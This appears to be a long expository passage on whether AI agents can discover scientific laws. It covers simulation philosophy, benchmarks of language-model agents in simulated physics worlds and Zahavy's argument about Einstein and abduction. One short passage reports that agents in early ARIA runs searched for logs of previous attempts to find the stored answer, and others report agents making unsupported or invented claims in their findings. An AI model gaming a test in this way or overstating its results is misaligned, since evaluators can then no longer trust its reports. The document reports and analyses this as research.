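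Useful weather forecasts have become longer by about a day per decade. Better models, faster computers and better observations all helped, so intelligence and measurement can both extend a forecast, though neither can keep extending it for long without the other.

### Does the reasoner have to collect the data?

These results show that some questions need new data, but none of the results depends on who collects the data. An agent could ask a clinic to set X to 2 in a group of patients, and could then tell from the average value of Y in the reply whether the hormone causes the symptom.

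A reasoner might still need experience running experiments to know which ones to ask for. Lampinen and colleagues tested this by training a simple agent to imitate records of an expert's experiments. Each record involved five variables with different causal links. The expert set each variable in turn to see which others changed, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. Variable D did not affect variable E in any of the records. The researchers then put the agent into worlds where D was the main influence on E and let it experiment. It discovered the link and came close to the best possible score, although it had never experimented during training.

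They also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. In a game described in words, it had to experiment to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. After seeing four worked examples that covered two of these properties, it could solve the game for the third, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

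Both tests used small, simple systems, and the training records contained well-designed experiments. The tests show that an agent can learn how to experiment from other people's experiments, but the agent still had to intervene in the new worlds to learn what caused what there.

Later studies tested how well newer models experiment. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) summarises a 2025 finding that language model agents could reliably discover how a machine worked when any one of several objects would switch it on, but failed when it needed more than one object at once. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), Samiei, Yiu and colleagues gave 306 adults and six language models a similar task, in which two of four objects could switch on the machine, either separately or only together.

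One group of people chose their own tests, and each member of a second group watched the tests and results of someone in the first. When the machine needed both objects, 69% of the first group identified the right ones, compared with 45% of the second, although both groups had seen the same evidence. People seem to learn more from tests they choose themselves, perhaps because each result answers a question they already had in mind. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's tests instead, and only 12% identified the objects. A scientist who asks a laboratory for one experiment and gets back the results of another is in a similar position.

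The language models did not consistently benefit from choosing their own tests, so the case for direct control is weaker for them than for people. When the machine needed both objects, GPT-5 found the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 trials, and 34 of 51 people did so, but the weakest model succeeded only once. Samiei and colleagues report that the models still lagged behind the best human explorers, but the study selected those people because they had answered perfectly, so no model could have been more accurate. Among successful attempts, the best people needed 8.5 tests on average, GPT-5 about 10.4 and people in general about 11.2.

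GPT-5 did all this by text, choosing which objects to put on a simulated machine and reading whether it had switched on.

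## Can a simulated experiment replace a real one?

GPT-5's machine existed only as a program, and Samiei and colleagues had already chosen which objects would switch it on. Engineers, chemists and weather forecasters also experiment on programs, but they want to learn about real bridges, molecules and storms. How far they can trust the results depends on what somebody put into the program and how that person knew it.

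### What a simulation computes

Beisbart and Norton (2012), in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, use a pendulum to show what happens inside a simulation. The angle *θ* of a pendulum of length *L* changes according to

d²*θ*/d*t*² = −(*g*/*L*) sin *θ*,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For small swings, sin *θ* is almost equal to *θ*, and anyone who knows some calculus can solve the equation on paper. For larger swings, a program can work in small steps. It starts with the pendulum at rest at its greatest angle *θ*₀, assumes that the acceleration stays constant for a short time Δ*t*, and calculates the new angle:

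*θ*(Δ*t*) = *θ*₀ − ½(*g*/*L*) sin *θ*₀ (Δ*t*)².

It then repeats the calculation from the new angle and speed. For a one-metre pendulum released at 60 degrees, this gives a period of 2.15 seconds if the steps are small enough, compared with 2.01 seconds from the formula for small swings.

The result contains two kinds of error. One comes from the size of the steps, and the programmer can estimate it without a real pendulum. With this simple method, halving the step changes the answer by roughly half of the original error. The other comes from the equation, which leaves out air resistance, so a pendulum that obeyed it would swing for ever. Smaller steps only bring the result closer to the solution of that incomplete equation. To detect the second error, someone has to watch a real pendulum slow down or know about drag from earlier measurements.

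The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* describes a simulation study, in the broad sense, as the whole process from choosing a model to drawing conclusions about the real system. Researchers make most of their assumptions when they choose the model. These include laws supported by earlier experiments, measured constants such as *g*, and simplifications that make the calculation possible.

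### An approximation that works for one property and fails for another

Simplifications matter a great deal in chemistry. Physicists know the equation that electrons in a solid obey, but solving it exactly for more than a few electrons takes an infeasible amount of computation. Density functional theory replaces the full description of all the electrons with their density, the amount of negative charge at each point. The replacement is exact in principle, but nobody has a usable exact formula for the part of the energy that depends on how the electrons avoid each other, so programs approximate it. A popular approximation is PBE, which Perdew, Burke and Ernzerhof published in 1996.

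PBE predicts the spacing of atoms in a crystal much better than it predicts the band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current. These are typical values for three well-studied solids, with the size of the crystal's repeating unit in ångströms (tenths of a nanometre) and the gap in electronvolts:

| Solid | Size, PBE | Size, measured | Band gap, PBE | Band gap, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
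| Diamond | 3.57 | 3.57 | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| Silicon | 5.47 | 5.43 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Germanium | 5.76 | 5.66 | about 0 | 0.7 |

The calculated sizes are within 2% of the measured values. But the calculated band gap is a quarter too small for diamond and half of what it should be for silicon, and the calculation wrongly predicts that germanium, a semiconductor, is a metal.

The atoms settle where the total energy is lowest, and PBE approximates changes in that energy well. Researchers usually calculate the gap from the energy levels of imaginary electrons that do not repel one another directly. The theory introduces these electrons to make the density easier to compute. Even with a perfect formula for the missing energy, the gap between those levels would not equal the real one.

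Suppose an agent uses PBE to search for solar cell materials, which work best with a gap of roughly 1.1 to 1.5 electronvolts. It would reject silicon, the material in most of the world's solar panels, because PBE gives silicon a gap of 0.6. Running the PBE calculation more precisely wouldn't correct this error. Approximations that require more computation get silicon's gap nearly right, and chemists know which ones to trust because they have compared them with measured gaps. An agent with access to those measurements could make the same comparison. For an unfamiliar kind of material, it would have to assume that the errors follow the same pattern.

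### Is running a simulation an experiment?

Beisbart and Norton distinguish two sources of knowledge. In discovery, as they use the word, people interfere with part of the world and observe what happens. In inference, people derive something new from what they already know. Beisbart and Norton argue that simulations yield knowledge only by inference.

Monte Carlo simulations are no exception, even though they use random numbers that nobody can foresee. In one of their examples, Beisbart and Norton average √(1 − *x*²) over random values of *x* between 0 and 1. The average should approach π/4, or 0.7854. In one series of runs, 100 random numbers gave 0.816, 1,000 gave 0.796 and 10,000 gave 0.785. With enough numbers, the answer hardly depends on which ones came up. Someone who generated them by rolling real dice would learn nothing new about the world except how the dice fell.

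If they are right, an agent with only a simulator can still discover new things by working out consequences of the program's assumptions that nobody had worked out before. But its conclusions about nature can be no better supported than those assumptions.

*Why computer simulations are not inferences* disputes this description. It accepts that simulations respect the logic of valid arguments, but denies that people use them or learn from them as they do with arguments. It calls simulations surrogate experiments, which scientists knowingly carry out on the wrong kind of system. This is probably a better description of how researchers work, since they often change a setting to see what happens. But a surrogate is informative only if it resembles the real system, so the agent is no better off under this description.

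In *Experiments versus models* (2005), Morgan compares the two in economics. She regards an experiment as a version of the real world inside an artificial environment, and a model as an artificial world built to represent the real one. Experiments therefore support stronger conclusions about the world and can also isolate new phenomena. A model may surprise its user, but an experiment can confound them by producing something that existing theory can't explain.

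Superconductivity is a good example of a discovery that confounded existing theory. In 1911, Heike Kamerlingh Onnes's laboratory cooled mercury to about 4 degrees above absolute zero and found that its electrical resistance vanished. Physicists could not properly explain this until 1957. An agent using a simulation built from the physics of 1911 could have cooled the mercury repeatedly without ever seeing its resistance vanish.

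The line between surprising and confounding is not always clear. *The Value of Surprise in Science* (French and Murphy, 2021) challenges it by considering thought experiments and theoretical derivations. A simulation from the 1950s also tests it. Fermi, Pasta, Ulam and Tsingou simulated a vibrating chain of identical springs whose pull was not quite proportional to how far they were stretched. They expected the energy to spread among many kinds of vibration, but nearly all of it returned to the one it had started in, and physicists took about a decade to begin to explain why. Theory had failed to predict the behaviour of equations that the researchers had written themselves. If real chains obeyed different equations, the simulation couldn't have revealed it.

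Parker (2009), in *Does matter really matter?*, argues that computer simulation studies are material experiments in a straightforward sense, because the computer is a physical system that people set up and observe. She also questions how much it matters whether the experimental system and its target are made of the same material. Arnold (2011), in *Tools for Evaluating the Consequences of Prior Knowledge, but no Experiments*, counts her among the philosophers who deny that this makes a difference, and he disagrees with them. Weather forecasting supports Parker, since a computer with this morning's observations predicts tomorrow's weather far better than a tank of moist air does, even though the tank contains the same material as the atmosphere.

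So working on a computer does not in itself disqualify an agent. But the agent needs grounds for believing that the program resembles its target in the respects that matter to the question. The program cannot supply those grounds, and neither does the fact that the computer is a physical object. Barberousse, Franceschelli and Imbert (2008), in *Computer simulations as experiments*, argue that simulations inform us about their targets because of what their symbols represent, not because they run on a physical machine.

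### SciExplorer

Researchers also build simulations with hidden rules, like ARIA's virtual worlds, to find out how well agents experiment.

In *Agentic Exploration of Physics Models*, Nägele and Marquardt (2025) gave GPT-5 simulated physical systems and almost no information about them. For a damped double pendulum, they told the agent, called SciExplorer, only that the system had two coordinates. It had up to 100 steps in which it could choose starting conditions, run the system, write Python code and look at plots. It then submitted a program meant to reproduce the system's behaviour.

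SciExplorer made five attempts at each mechanical system and got at least one right for all but three systems. For waves and fields, it made six attempts at each case and found the right model at least once in all but one. It also recovered the laws of several systems of quantum spins, the tiny magnets that physicists use as models of solids. It often began by looking for symmetries, conserved quantities or regular oscillations, as a physicist would, then proposed terms for an equation and fitted them to the data.

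With a real system, one could also pick the best of several attempts by testing each proposed law on new experiments. The agent was worse at picking the best attempt itself. It reliably chose a correct law when at least one attempt was exactly right, but when all were wrong, it often chose one that looked qualitatively right over the one that fit best.

In quantum systems, the agent often tried too narrow a range of experiments, so it could end up with a wrong law that fitted every measurement it had taken. In other cases it found the right form but got a sign wrong or missed a factor of two. It also overlooked clues in its own plots, such as a fast oscillation on top of a slow trend. Most often, though, it settled on a law before analysing the data thoroughly, without having missed anything obvious.

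SciExplorer did worse on unusual systems, probably because it relied on what GPT-5 knew about common ones. It never solved the wave system in which Nägele and Marquardt had included an artificial term that no physicist would expect. They argue that real systems usually combine known ingredients. That is fair for most research, but the worse results on unusual systems make the high scores weaker evidence that the agent could find a law unlike any in its training data.

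### Does the agent choose useful experiments?

Nägele and Marquardt compared an exploration by SciExplorer with an attempt by a model that had no tools and received plots from the same number of randomly chosen experiments. The model without tools couldn't find the correct law. But it could neither choose its experiments nor run code, so the comparison doesn't show which limitation mattered.

The 22 simulated worlds in *DiscoverPhysics* contain particles that move under strange laws. In some, forces reverse direction over time or invisible particles attract visible ones. An agent has up to 16 rounds to place test particles and choose when to observe them. It then submits a written explanation and a program that predicts the particles' paths. The agent passes if its predictions have a normalised error below 10% and another language model gives its explanation at least 9 points out of 10 on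 a human-written rubric.

Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of the worlds with one attempt at each and 50% with five. GPT-5.5 passed 21.7% with one attempt and 36.4% with five, although its predictions were more accurate than Claude's. The best of the six open models, Qwen3.5, passed 9.1% with five attempts.

In one version of the test, the program chose the particles' starting conditions at random, and the agent only interpreted the results. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both did better when they chose the conditions themselves, while open models did about equally well either way. This is better evidence that control over experiments helps than Samiei and colleagues found with their switching machine, perhaps because random experiments more easily miss what matters in a complicated world. Opus 4.7 improved steadily with more rounds. GPT-5.5's pass rate stopped rising after about four rounds, but its predictions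 kept getting more accurate, which suggests that it was refining the constants of a law it had already settled on.

Two of Opus 4.7's runs in the same world show how much the choice of measurement time can matter. The force between the particles periodically switched between attraction and repulsion. In one run, the agent saw the velocities oscillate, measured for longer and found the law. In the other, it decided early that the force simply weakened with distance, then measured over shorter and shorter times, which were too short to reveal the reversal.

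The researchers also examined 50 runs, in the 11 public worlds, whose predictions were too inaccurate to pass:

| What the agent failed to do | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consider the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
| Calculate correctly when particles come close together | 2 | 8 |
| Design experiments that separate competing hypotheses | 8 | 1 |
| Write code that matched its own reasoning | 5 | 0 |
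| Distinguish a real effect from noise | 4 | 0 |
| Act on warning signs from the fitting tool | 2 | 2 |
| Know when to stop experimenting | 3 | 0 |

Opus 4.7 sorted the failures, including its own, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. Many of the failures have little to do with discovery. In a world with an ordinary inverse-square attraction, for example, four of GPT-5.5's five runs found the correct force but failed because one test sent a particle straight through the centre, where the formula gives an infinite force and the agent's program broke down.

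The failures with hidden particles are more serious. In that world, no agent proposed that something invisible was attracting the test particles. In one run, Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration 6.7 times as large as the visible particles could explain. Such a result should puzzle an experimenter, but Opus 4.7 attributed it to noise and chaotic motion.

Scoring explanations also causes problems. In one world, Qwen3.5 proposed an inverse-square force and predicted the particles' paths almost perfectly, but scored 5 out of 10 because the rubric required a specific mathematical operator. This world appears to be one of the two in which no permitted experiment could distinguish that operator from a power law.

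*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) scores agents only on how well they predict new experiments, because different hidden mechanisms can predict the same results. In one of its simulated chemical reactions, the rate rises exponentially with temperature. After 15 experiments, an agent competing with Murphy's proposed a formula that raised temperature to the power of 25.8. A steep power can approximate an exponential over a narrow range, but the formula also handled other inputs badly, and it failed the test. On a reaction that did follow a power law, the same agent predicted better than Murphy's.

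### Exploring without a task

The tasks given to SciExplorer and the agents in *DiscoverPhysics* reveal that there is a law to find. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed that clue by asking 12 models to freely explore simulated rooms containing balls and boxes and report what they learned. The agents had up to 100 turns to push, throw and carry objects or build their own apparatus. One room had ordinary physics, and each of the other 14 had one altered law, such as heavier objects falling more slowly.

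A discovery counted only if the report stated the law correctly and the agent's experiments supported everything in it. GPT-6 Astra made discoveries in 16.7% of its runs in the altered rooms, and the other 11 models made none.

Those zeros understate how well the other models did. Claude Opus 5 identified the altered law in 16.7% of its runs, close to Astra's 19.0%, but the judge found unsupported claims in all of its reports. A single overstated claim failed a report, and the judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, comes from the company that makes Astra. Six other models also failed the evidence requirement in every altered room, so Astra's lead may come as much from cautious reporting as from better experiments.

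In one room, a red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided. They might have swapped colours, or each might have flipped to the other colour. Astra collided two red balls, which would stay red if balls swapped colours and turn blue if they flipped. They stayed red. In another room, a force pushed the red ball north but paused after any push or throw. Astra noticed the ball starting to move by itself, postponed what it was doing and worked out the delay. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart and carried on with its original plan.

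Astra's discovery rate rose from 16.7% to 28.6% when Yang and colleagues told it that the laws might be altered and gave it a clue specific to each room. They made both changes at once, so it is unclear how much knowing there was something to find helped. Raising the limit to 500 turns did not help, because Astra usually stopped after about 40. When it could not build apparatus, its rate fell to 4.8%.

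The room with ordinary physics tested whether the agents would invent discoveries. The judge rejected 36.1% of the reports on it for claiming altered laws or giving unsupported explanations. For example, DeepSeek's model inferred that a grey tile had low friction from the fact that a ball travelled farther on it. But the ball was already moving before each push, and different starting speeds could explain the difference in distance.

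### Searching for a good material

Rowstron and Chadha did not penalise false laws in their ARIA trial, so a run that found three real laws and invented two more could score the same as one that found three and stopped. They also counted only the best of each model's three runs in each world. Their scores therefore measure what an agent can find, but give little information about how often a scientist could believe its report.

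Agents also had a practical task. They had to find a good mixture for an invented alloy with 40 adjustable ingredients, using noisy readings of four properties. Each experiment after the first 15 lowered the score. The final score was based on the mixture's true quality, so an agent that trusted one lucky reading could score poorly.

Letting agents write code did not reliably improve their scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the best materials on average when it could write programs, but it used about 159 experiments per run, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. Some of its programs were too ambitious to finish in the time allowed. The extra 124 experiments had little consequence in a simulator beyond the penalty the researchers chose, but they would take about four months in a laboratory that ran one experiment a day.

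### What success in a simulated world is evidence of

The designers of a simulated world know its hidden law, so they can check whether an agent found it. They also made the law up, so the agent can't just recall it. Such tests are therefore good evidence about whether an agent can notice an anomaly, choose an experiment that separates two explanations, and revise its view. Designers can also run the same world many times to measure how reliable the agent is, which can't be judged from one famous discovery.

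However, a simulated world has its answer stored somewhere, and an agent may find it without experimenting. In ARIA's early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts, so Rowstron and Chadha had to isolate each run. Looking up earlier results is sensible in ordinary research, but it spoils a test of whether the agent can discover the law by experiment.

Skills learned in simulation may also transfer badly to a real laboratory. *DiscoverPhysics* adds random noise to its observations but none of the systematic errors of real instruments. Averaging 100 independent readings, each with a random error of 5%, reduces the error to about 0.5%, but averaging doesn't help if the thermometer always reads one degree too high. An agent that has only dealt with random noise may respond to every doubtful result by repeating the measurement, even when it should check the instrument.

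An agent's score in these simulated worlds doesn't show whether the law it found holds in nature. Many physics laboratories already control their equipment through code, so Nägele and Marquardt expect that SciExplorer could run real experiments too. The agent could choose settings and read numbers as before, but real measurements could contradict assumptions that everyone involved had made.

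## Does forming a new theory require sensory experience?

An agent can only test a theory that somebody has thought of, however good its instruments are. Zahavy argues that a language model couldn't have thought of general relativity, because it has never seen, held or dropped anything.

### Three kinds of inference

Zahavy builds on a distinction by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who illustrated it with a bag of beans. The rule is that all the beans from this bag are white, the case is that these beans are from this bag, and the result is that these beans are white.

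| Inference | Starts from | Arrives at |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rule and case | Result |
| Induction | Case and result | Rule |
| Abduction | Rule and result | Case |

Only deduction guarantees its conclusion. White beans on a table might have come from another bag, so abduction gives only a possible explanation. Zahavy also counts inventing a new rule to explain a surprising result as abduction, since general relativity required a new rule. Induction also produces rules, but he thinks it needs many examples, while abduction can start from a single puzzling one.

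His argument has four steps:

1. When Einstein began, almost no observations conflicted with Newton's theory of gravity, so a system that learns by reducing its errors would have had nothing to reduce.
2. Deduction couldn't have supplied the axioms of the new theory, because deduction starts from axioms.
3. Einstein reached them by abduction, imagining physical situations and drawing on what such situations feel like.
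4. A language model has no physical experience to draw on, so it can't do this.

According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that models can choose the most plausible of several known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. He denies only that they can invent an explanation that language has no template for yet. He has since written on X that he never meant language models can't make discoveries, and he added that larger versions of current systems might even invent new physics.

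### Einstein's route to general relativity

Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity covered only observers moving at a constant velocity, and it conflicted with Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at any distance. In 1907, while writing a review of the theory, he had what he called the happiest thought of his life, that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space. When the physicist lets go of objects, the floor accelerates toward them, so they all seem to fall at the same rate. Einstein concluded that uniform acceleration and uniform gravity have the same effects, which is the equivalence principle. By 1912 he had inferred that gravity bends light and slows clocks.

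Einstein then needed the mathematics of curved space, and his friend Marcel Grossmann helped him. They came close to the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly believed the equations did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. They published an incorrect theory in 1913, and Einstein took two years to correct it. He presented the final equations on 25 November 1915.

Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly have derived those equations from Einstein's physical assumptions, and perhaps caught the 1913 error. A model might even have noticed that Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism conflicts with Newton's mechanics. His argument therefore depends on one step, inventing principles such as the equivalence principle.

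### Was there really nothing to go on?

Mercury's orbit already conflicted with Newton's theory, but Zahavy replies that astronomers blamed an undiscovered planet, Vulcan, and that a system looking for the simplest description of the data might well have done the same. The guess was sensible, because similar reasoning had led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. The data didn't identify the cause of the conflict, and in 1894 another astronomer, Asaph Hall, proposed that gravity weakens with distance to the power of 2.00000016 instead of 2.

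They were much better at testing a theory once somebody had proposed it. This is how much each theory adds to the turning of Mercury's orbit, beyond the pull of the known planets in Newton's theory:

| Theory | Seconds of arc per century |
|---|---|
| Newton | 0 |
| Gunnar Nordström, 1913 | −7 |
| Einstein and Grossmann, 1913 | 18 |
| General relativity, 1915 | 43 |
| Observed | about 43 |

An agent that could propose many theories could have used this one old figure for Mercury's orbit to reject most of them. Einstein had already written in a letter of December 1907 that he hoped his work on gravity would explain the orbit.

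He also had a striking regularity to explain. Mass appears twice in Newton's account of a falling body,

*m*ᵢ*a* = *m*_g *g*,

where *m*ᵢ is the body's resistance to acceleration and *m*_g determines how strongly gravity pulls it. All bodies fall alike only if the two masses are always equal. Loránd Eötvös had confirmed this to about one part in a billion, but Newton's theory gives no reason for it. Einstein wrote that his happiest thought gave this "uncommonly peculiar experimental law" a deep physical meaning. He was explaining a measurement, though not one that Newton's theory got wrong.

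The first step of Zahavy's argument, about errors, is persuasive for programs that fit curves but much weaker for language models. A program trained to predict the positions of planets would have had only a tiny error left to reduce. But a language model learns to predict text, and the physics texts of 1907 discussed the conflict between the theories. Someone could ask a trained model to resolve that conflict, and it could try without further training.

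### Did Einstein have to imagine falling?

Nobody can deduce an axiom within its own theory, but it may follow from the axioms of another. In 1964 the physicist Steven Weinberg derived the equality of gravitational and inertial mass from special relativity and quantum mechanics, assuming that a certain kind of massless particle carries gravity. Part of the equivalence principle can therefore be reached without imagining a fall. But Weinberg had hindsight and quantum mechanics, which did not exist in 1907, so his derivation doesn't show that anyone could have found general relativity this way at the time.

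A physicist of 1907 could also have found a clue in the equations. Mechanics textbooks had long explained that to describe motion inside a box with acceleration *A*, one adds a force of −*m*ᵢ*A* to each object. Gravity adds a force of *m*_g *g*. Since inertial mass *m*ᵢ equals gravitational mass *m*_g, both forces are proportional to the same mass, and a reader might wonder whether they are the same force. This looks like the kind of hypothesis that, on Farmer's account, needs only a notation that makes the match visible.

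Sensation can't have supplied the boldest part of the principle, which is that it applies to all of physics and not just to falling objects. Suppose a beam of light crosses a box three metres wide that accelerates at the same rate as a falling stone. The light takes ten billionths of a second, and in that time the box moves by

½ × 9.8 × (10⁻⁸)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres,

less than a third of the width of a proton. Relative to the box, the beam bends by that amount, so if the principle holds for light, gravity must bend light too. Nobody has ever felt or seen anything of the kind. Einstein extended the principle this far because he wanted the laws of physics to treat accelerated observers like any others.

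Einstein said that words seemed to play no role in his thinking. He was probably right about that, but his experience doesn't show that other methods would fail. Zahavy himself mentions discoverers who relied on something other than physical sensation, such as Kepler, whose Neoplatonic beliefs led him to put the sun at the centre. Ian Leslie, in a newsletter discussing Zahavy's paper, adds Michael Faraday, who expected separate forces to be connected because he believed God had made an orderly world. People can put such convictions into words, and Leslie says they work like search heuristics.

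### Are thought experiments arguments?

Philosophers have a related dispute about what thought experiments are. The standard example is Galileo's argument against Aristotle, who held that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones. If Aristotle were right, a light stone tied to a heavy one would hold it back, so the pair would fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair would also fall faster, because it is heavier. From this contradiction, Galileo concluded that all bodies fall at the same speed.

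John Norton, a philosopher and historian of physics, holds that thought experiments are arguments with picturesque details that the conclusion doesn't depend on. The contradiction in Galileo's thought experiment about falling bodies shows that Aristotle was wrong, but the conclusion that all bodies fall alike needs a further premise, that nothing except weight could affect their speed. This premise is false in air, where a feather falls more slowly than a coin. Norton thinks that if we learn something about nature from a thought experiment, its premises must ultimately come from experience.

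James Robert Brown, in *The Laboratory of the Mind* (1991), holds that a few thought experiments give us knowledge that we neither derive from old data nor get from new data. In Galileo's case, he thinks we grasp the law directly, much as some philosophers think we grasp mathematical truths.

If Norton is right, a system that handles only text can state and check any thought experiment, taking the premises from other people's written observations. This doesn't completely answer Zahavy, because Norton's view is mainly about what justifies the conclusion. An argument may be easy to write down afterwards and still be very hard to think of without a picture.

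If Brown is right, a text-only system might lack the ability to grasp laws directly. But he describes this ability as intellectual rather than bodily, so there is no reason to expect that a camera or a sense of balance would provide it. The philosopher Nancy Nersessian offers a third view, which suits Zahavy's position better. She holds that people doing thought experiments manipulate a mental model of the situation, which need not consist of sentences. But her account describes how people think, and it leaves open whether a program could do the same job in another way.

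Zahavy takes his outline of Einstein's path from Norton, who also argued, together with Beisbart, that computer simulations are inferences. One can therefore accept the history Zahavy relies on and still reject his claim that Einstein's thought experiments depended on sensation.

### Would a world model supply what is missing?

Zahavy's proposed remedy is a world model that is physically consistent and responds to an agent's actions. He contrasts Google's video generator Veo, which shows an apple falling because apples usually fall in its training videos, with Google's Genie, which lets an agent act inside the scene it generates. Even a controllable simulator yields no new measurements, so if Zahavy's argument is sound, it shows that AI needs a substitute for sensory experience, but not that it needs a laboratory.

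It is also unclear whether such a simulator would have led anyone to general relativity. Programmers could have built one from the physics of 1907, in which gravity pulls on matter but not on light. An agent using it could shine one beam across a box at rest on the ground and another across a box accelerating in space. The beam would stay straight in the first box and bend in the second. The agent would conclude that gravity and acceleration are different, which would be true in the simulator. To reach the equivalence principle, it would have to suspect that the simulator was wrong. A simulator trained on ordinary videos would not help either, because gravity bends light far too little for the effect to be visible in them.

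### Predicting orbits without finding the law

Zahavy also cites an experiment on whether a model that predicts well has learned the underlying law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting stars. Given only positions at regular intervals, the model learned to predict the next position almost perfectly, even in solar systems that were not in its training data.

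The researchers then trained the model further on a small sample of the true forces on the planets and had it predict the rest. A model that had learned Newton's law should need few examples, but this one predicted the forces badly. A program that searches for formulas found a different law in the model's predictions for each of five samples of solar systems. One law made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law all five times from the predictions of a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

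One could object that the force on a small planet depends on its mass, which its orbit doesn't reveal because bodies of any mass fall at the same rate. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the model two true forces from each test system, which is enough to work out the other forces from the distances. When they also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, the recovered law was still nonsense.

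In a further small test, they gave three language models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of planets in five solar systems and ten values of the force in each, without telling them that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, though the models had learned Newton's law in training and could have applied it if they had identified what the numbers were.

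A follow-up paper, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), traces part of the transformer's failure to the form of its data. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with unrelated labels, so it had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and in its internal map a circular orbit broke up into four clouds of points. Without a reliable measure of distance, the model was unlikely to find a law that depends on it.

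They trained new models on continuous coordinates and added noise to the positions during training, so that small errors would not build up. These models predicted well, but those that could see many earlier positions represented the shape of the ellipse, as Kepler had, more accurately than the force. Liu and colleagues then let a model see only the last two positions. For short intervals Δ*t*, the next position is approximately

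2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δ*t*².

A model with only two positions can't fit an ellipse, so it has to work out the acceleration, which depends on the force. The researchers measured how accurately they could read each quantity from the model's internal activity, where 1 is perfect:

| Positions the model could see | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
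| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The model given 100 positions predicted better because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training a model only to predict well may therefore make it less likely to learn the deeper law.

This is far from discovering gravity. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's law requires two, and they found the force inside the model because they knew what to look for. The model never produced a written law. They also didn't test whether a model could apply the law to a new task, as Vafa and colleagues had. Still, the improvement came from a better data format and a shorter memory, neither of which gave the model anything like a sense of falling.

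### Models that have read only old texts

A more direct test would be to train a language model only on texts from before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery itself. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on texts up to 1911 could find general relativity. Willison reports that the developers of Talkie, a model trained on texts from before 1931, quote this question. But Talkie can't answer it, because books about relativity had been available for years by 1931. Its developers also used modern models to help train its chat version, and those models may have passed on later ideas.

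Later knowledge is hard to keep out of even the main training data, where a modern preface or a misdated text can reveal an answer. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks with questions about 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025. If a model correctly recalls an event from after its cutoff date, later knowledge has probably leaked into its training data.

Another model, GPT-1900, learned from 22 billion tokens of text written before 1900. According to the model's description, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, its developer then used reinforcement learning to train it to explain why nineteenth-century physics fails to account for observations such as radioactive decay. This is easier than what Einstein did, because the prompt presents an observation that doesn't fit, so the model doesn't have to find the problem itself.

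Ordinary models have read about the famous discoveries, so researchers can instead disguise them. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a model with 20 billion parameters pairs of rival explanations, such as relativity and Lorentz's theory of the ether, and asked which one reinterpreted the existing theory. Three of the five pairs were historical and two were invented. The model chose correctly in 87% of 60 trials when the pairs had their usual names, but in only 48% when the researchers renamed everything, which is no better than guessing. It still recognised relativity every time, because the expression (1 − *v*²)^(−1/2) identifies it. On the other four pairs, it was right in only 17 of 48 trials.

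The model had apparently been relying on memory, so its success with the named pairs is poor evidence that it could recognise a new theory. But this result comes from one small model, and choosing between two explanations is a different task from inventing one.

If a model trained only on texts from before 1907 arrived at the equivalence principle, Zahavy's claim would be wrong, because such a model would have no more sensory experience than any other. A failure would be harder to interpret. Current models learn from trillions of tokens, hundreds of times more than GPT-1900 had, so a model limited to old texts might fail because it had too little training data. A fairer comparison would be to train two such models on the same texts and give only one a world model.

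### Leaving the leap to people

Hacker Noon's *LLMs Can't Jump and They Shouldn't Have To* (2026) accepts that Zahavy is probably right about the limitation but denies that it matters much. It proposes that models search the literature for contradictions and unexplained results, people suggest explanations, and models then check what follows from them.

The essay's historical example is Einstein's job at the Swiss patent office, where he reviewed applications for devices that synchronised distant clocks. The historian Peter Galison has argued that this work helped shape special relativity, which depends on what it means for two distant clocks to show the same time. Historians debate how much it contributed, but if Galison is right, part of Einstein's inspiration came from technical documents, which a language model can also read.

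*LLMs Can’t Jump and They Shouldn’t Have To* bases its division of labour on chess, where teams of people and programs once beat programs playing alone. Programs have since caught up, as the essay acknowledges, so the comparison gives little reason to think people will always be needed for the leap. The essay also claims that the leap was never the bottleneck, because scientists lose far more time to reading, failed replications and tedious mathematics than to a shortage of ideas. It offers no data for this, and its list leaves out the time scientists spend waiting for their own experiments.

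## What do real laboratories add, and do they set the pace?

Experimental scientists spend much of their time preparing samples, running machines and waiting for them to finish. If software connects an agent to those machines, the agent can direct some of this work. It then receives the measurements as text, just as it receives a compiler's error messages.

### How a laboratory becomes a tool

The agent writes a design that lists what to mix, in what amounts, and what to measure. A program checks whether the laboratory can carry out the design. Other software then turns it into commands for the machines, or people do the work by hand. The harness adds the measurements to the agent's context, and the agent writes the next design.

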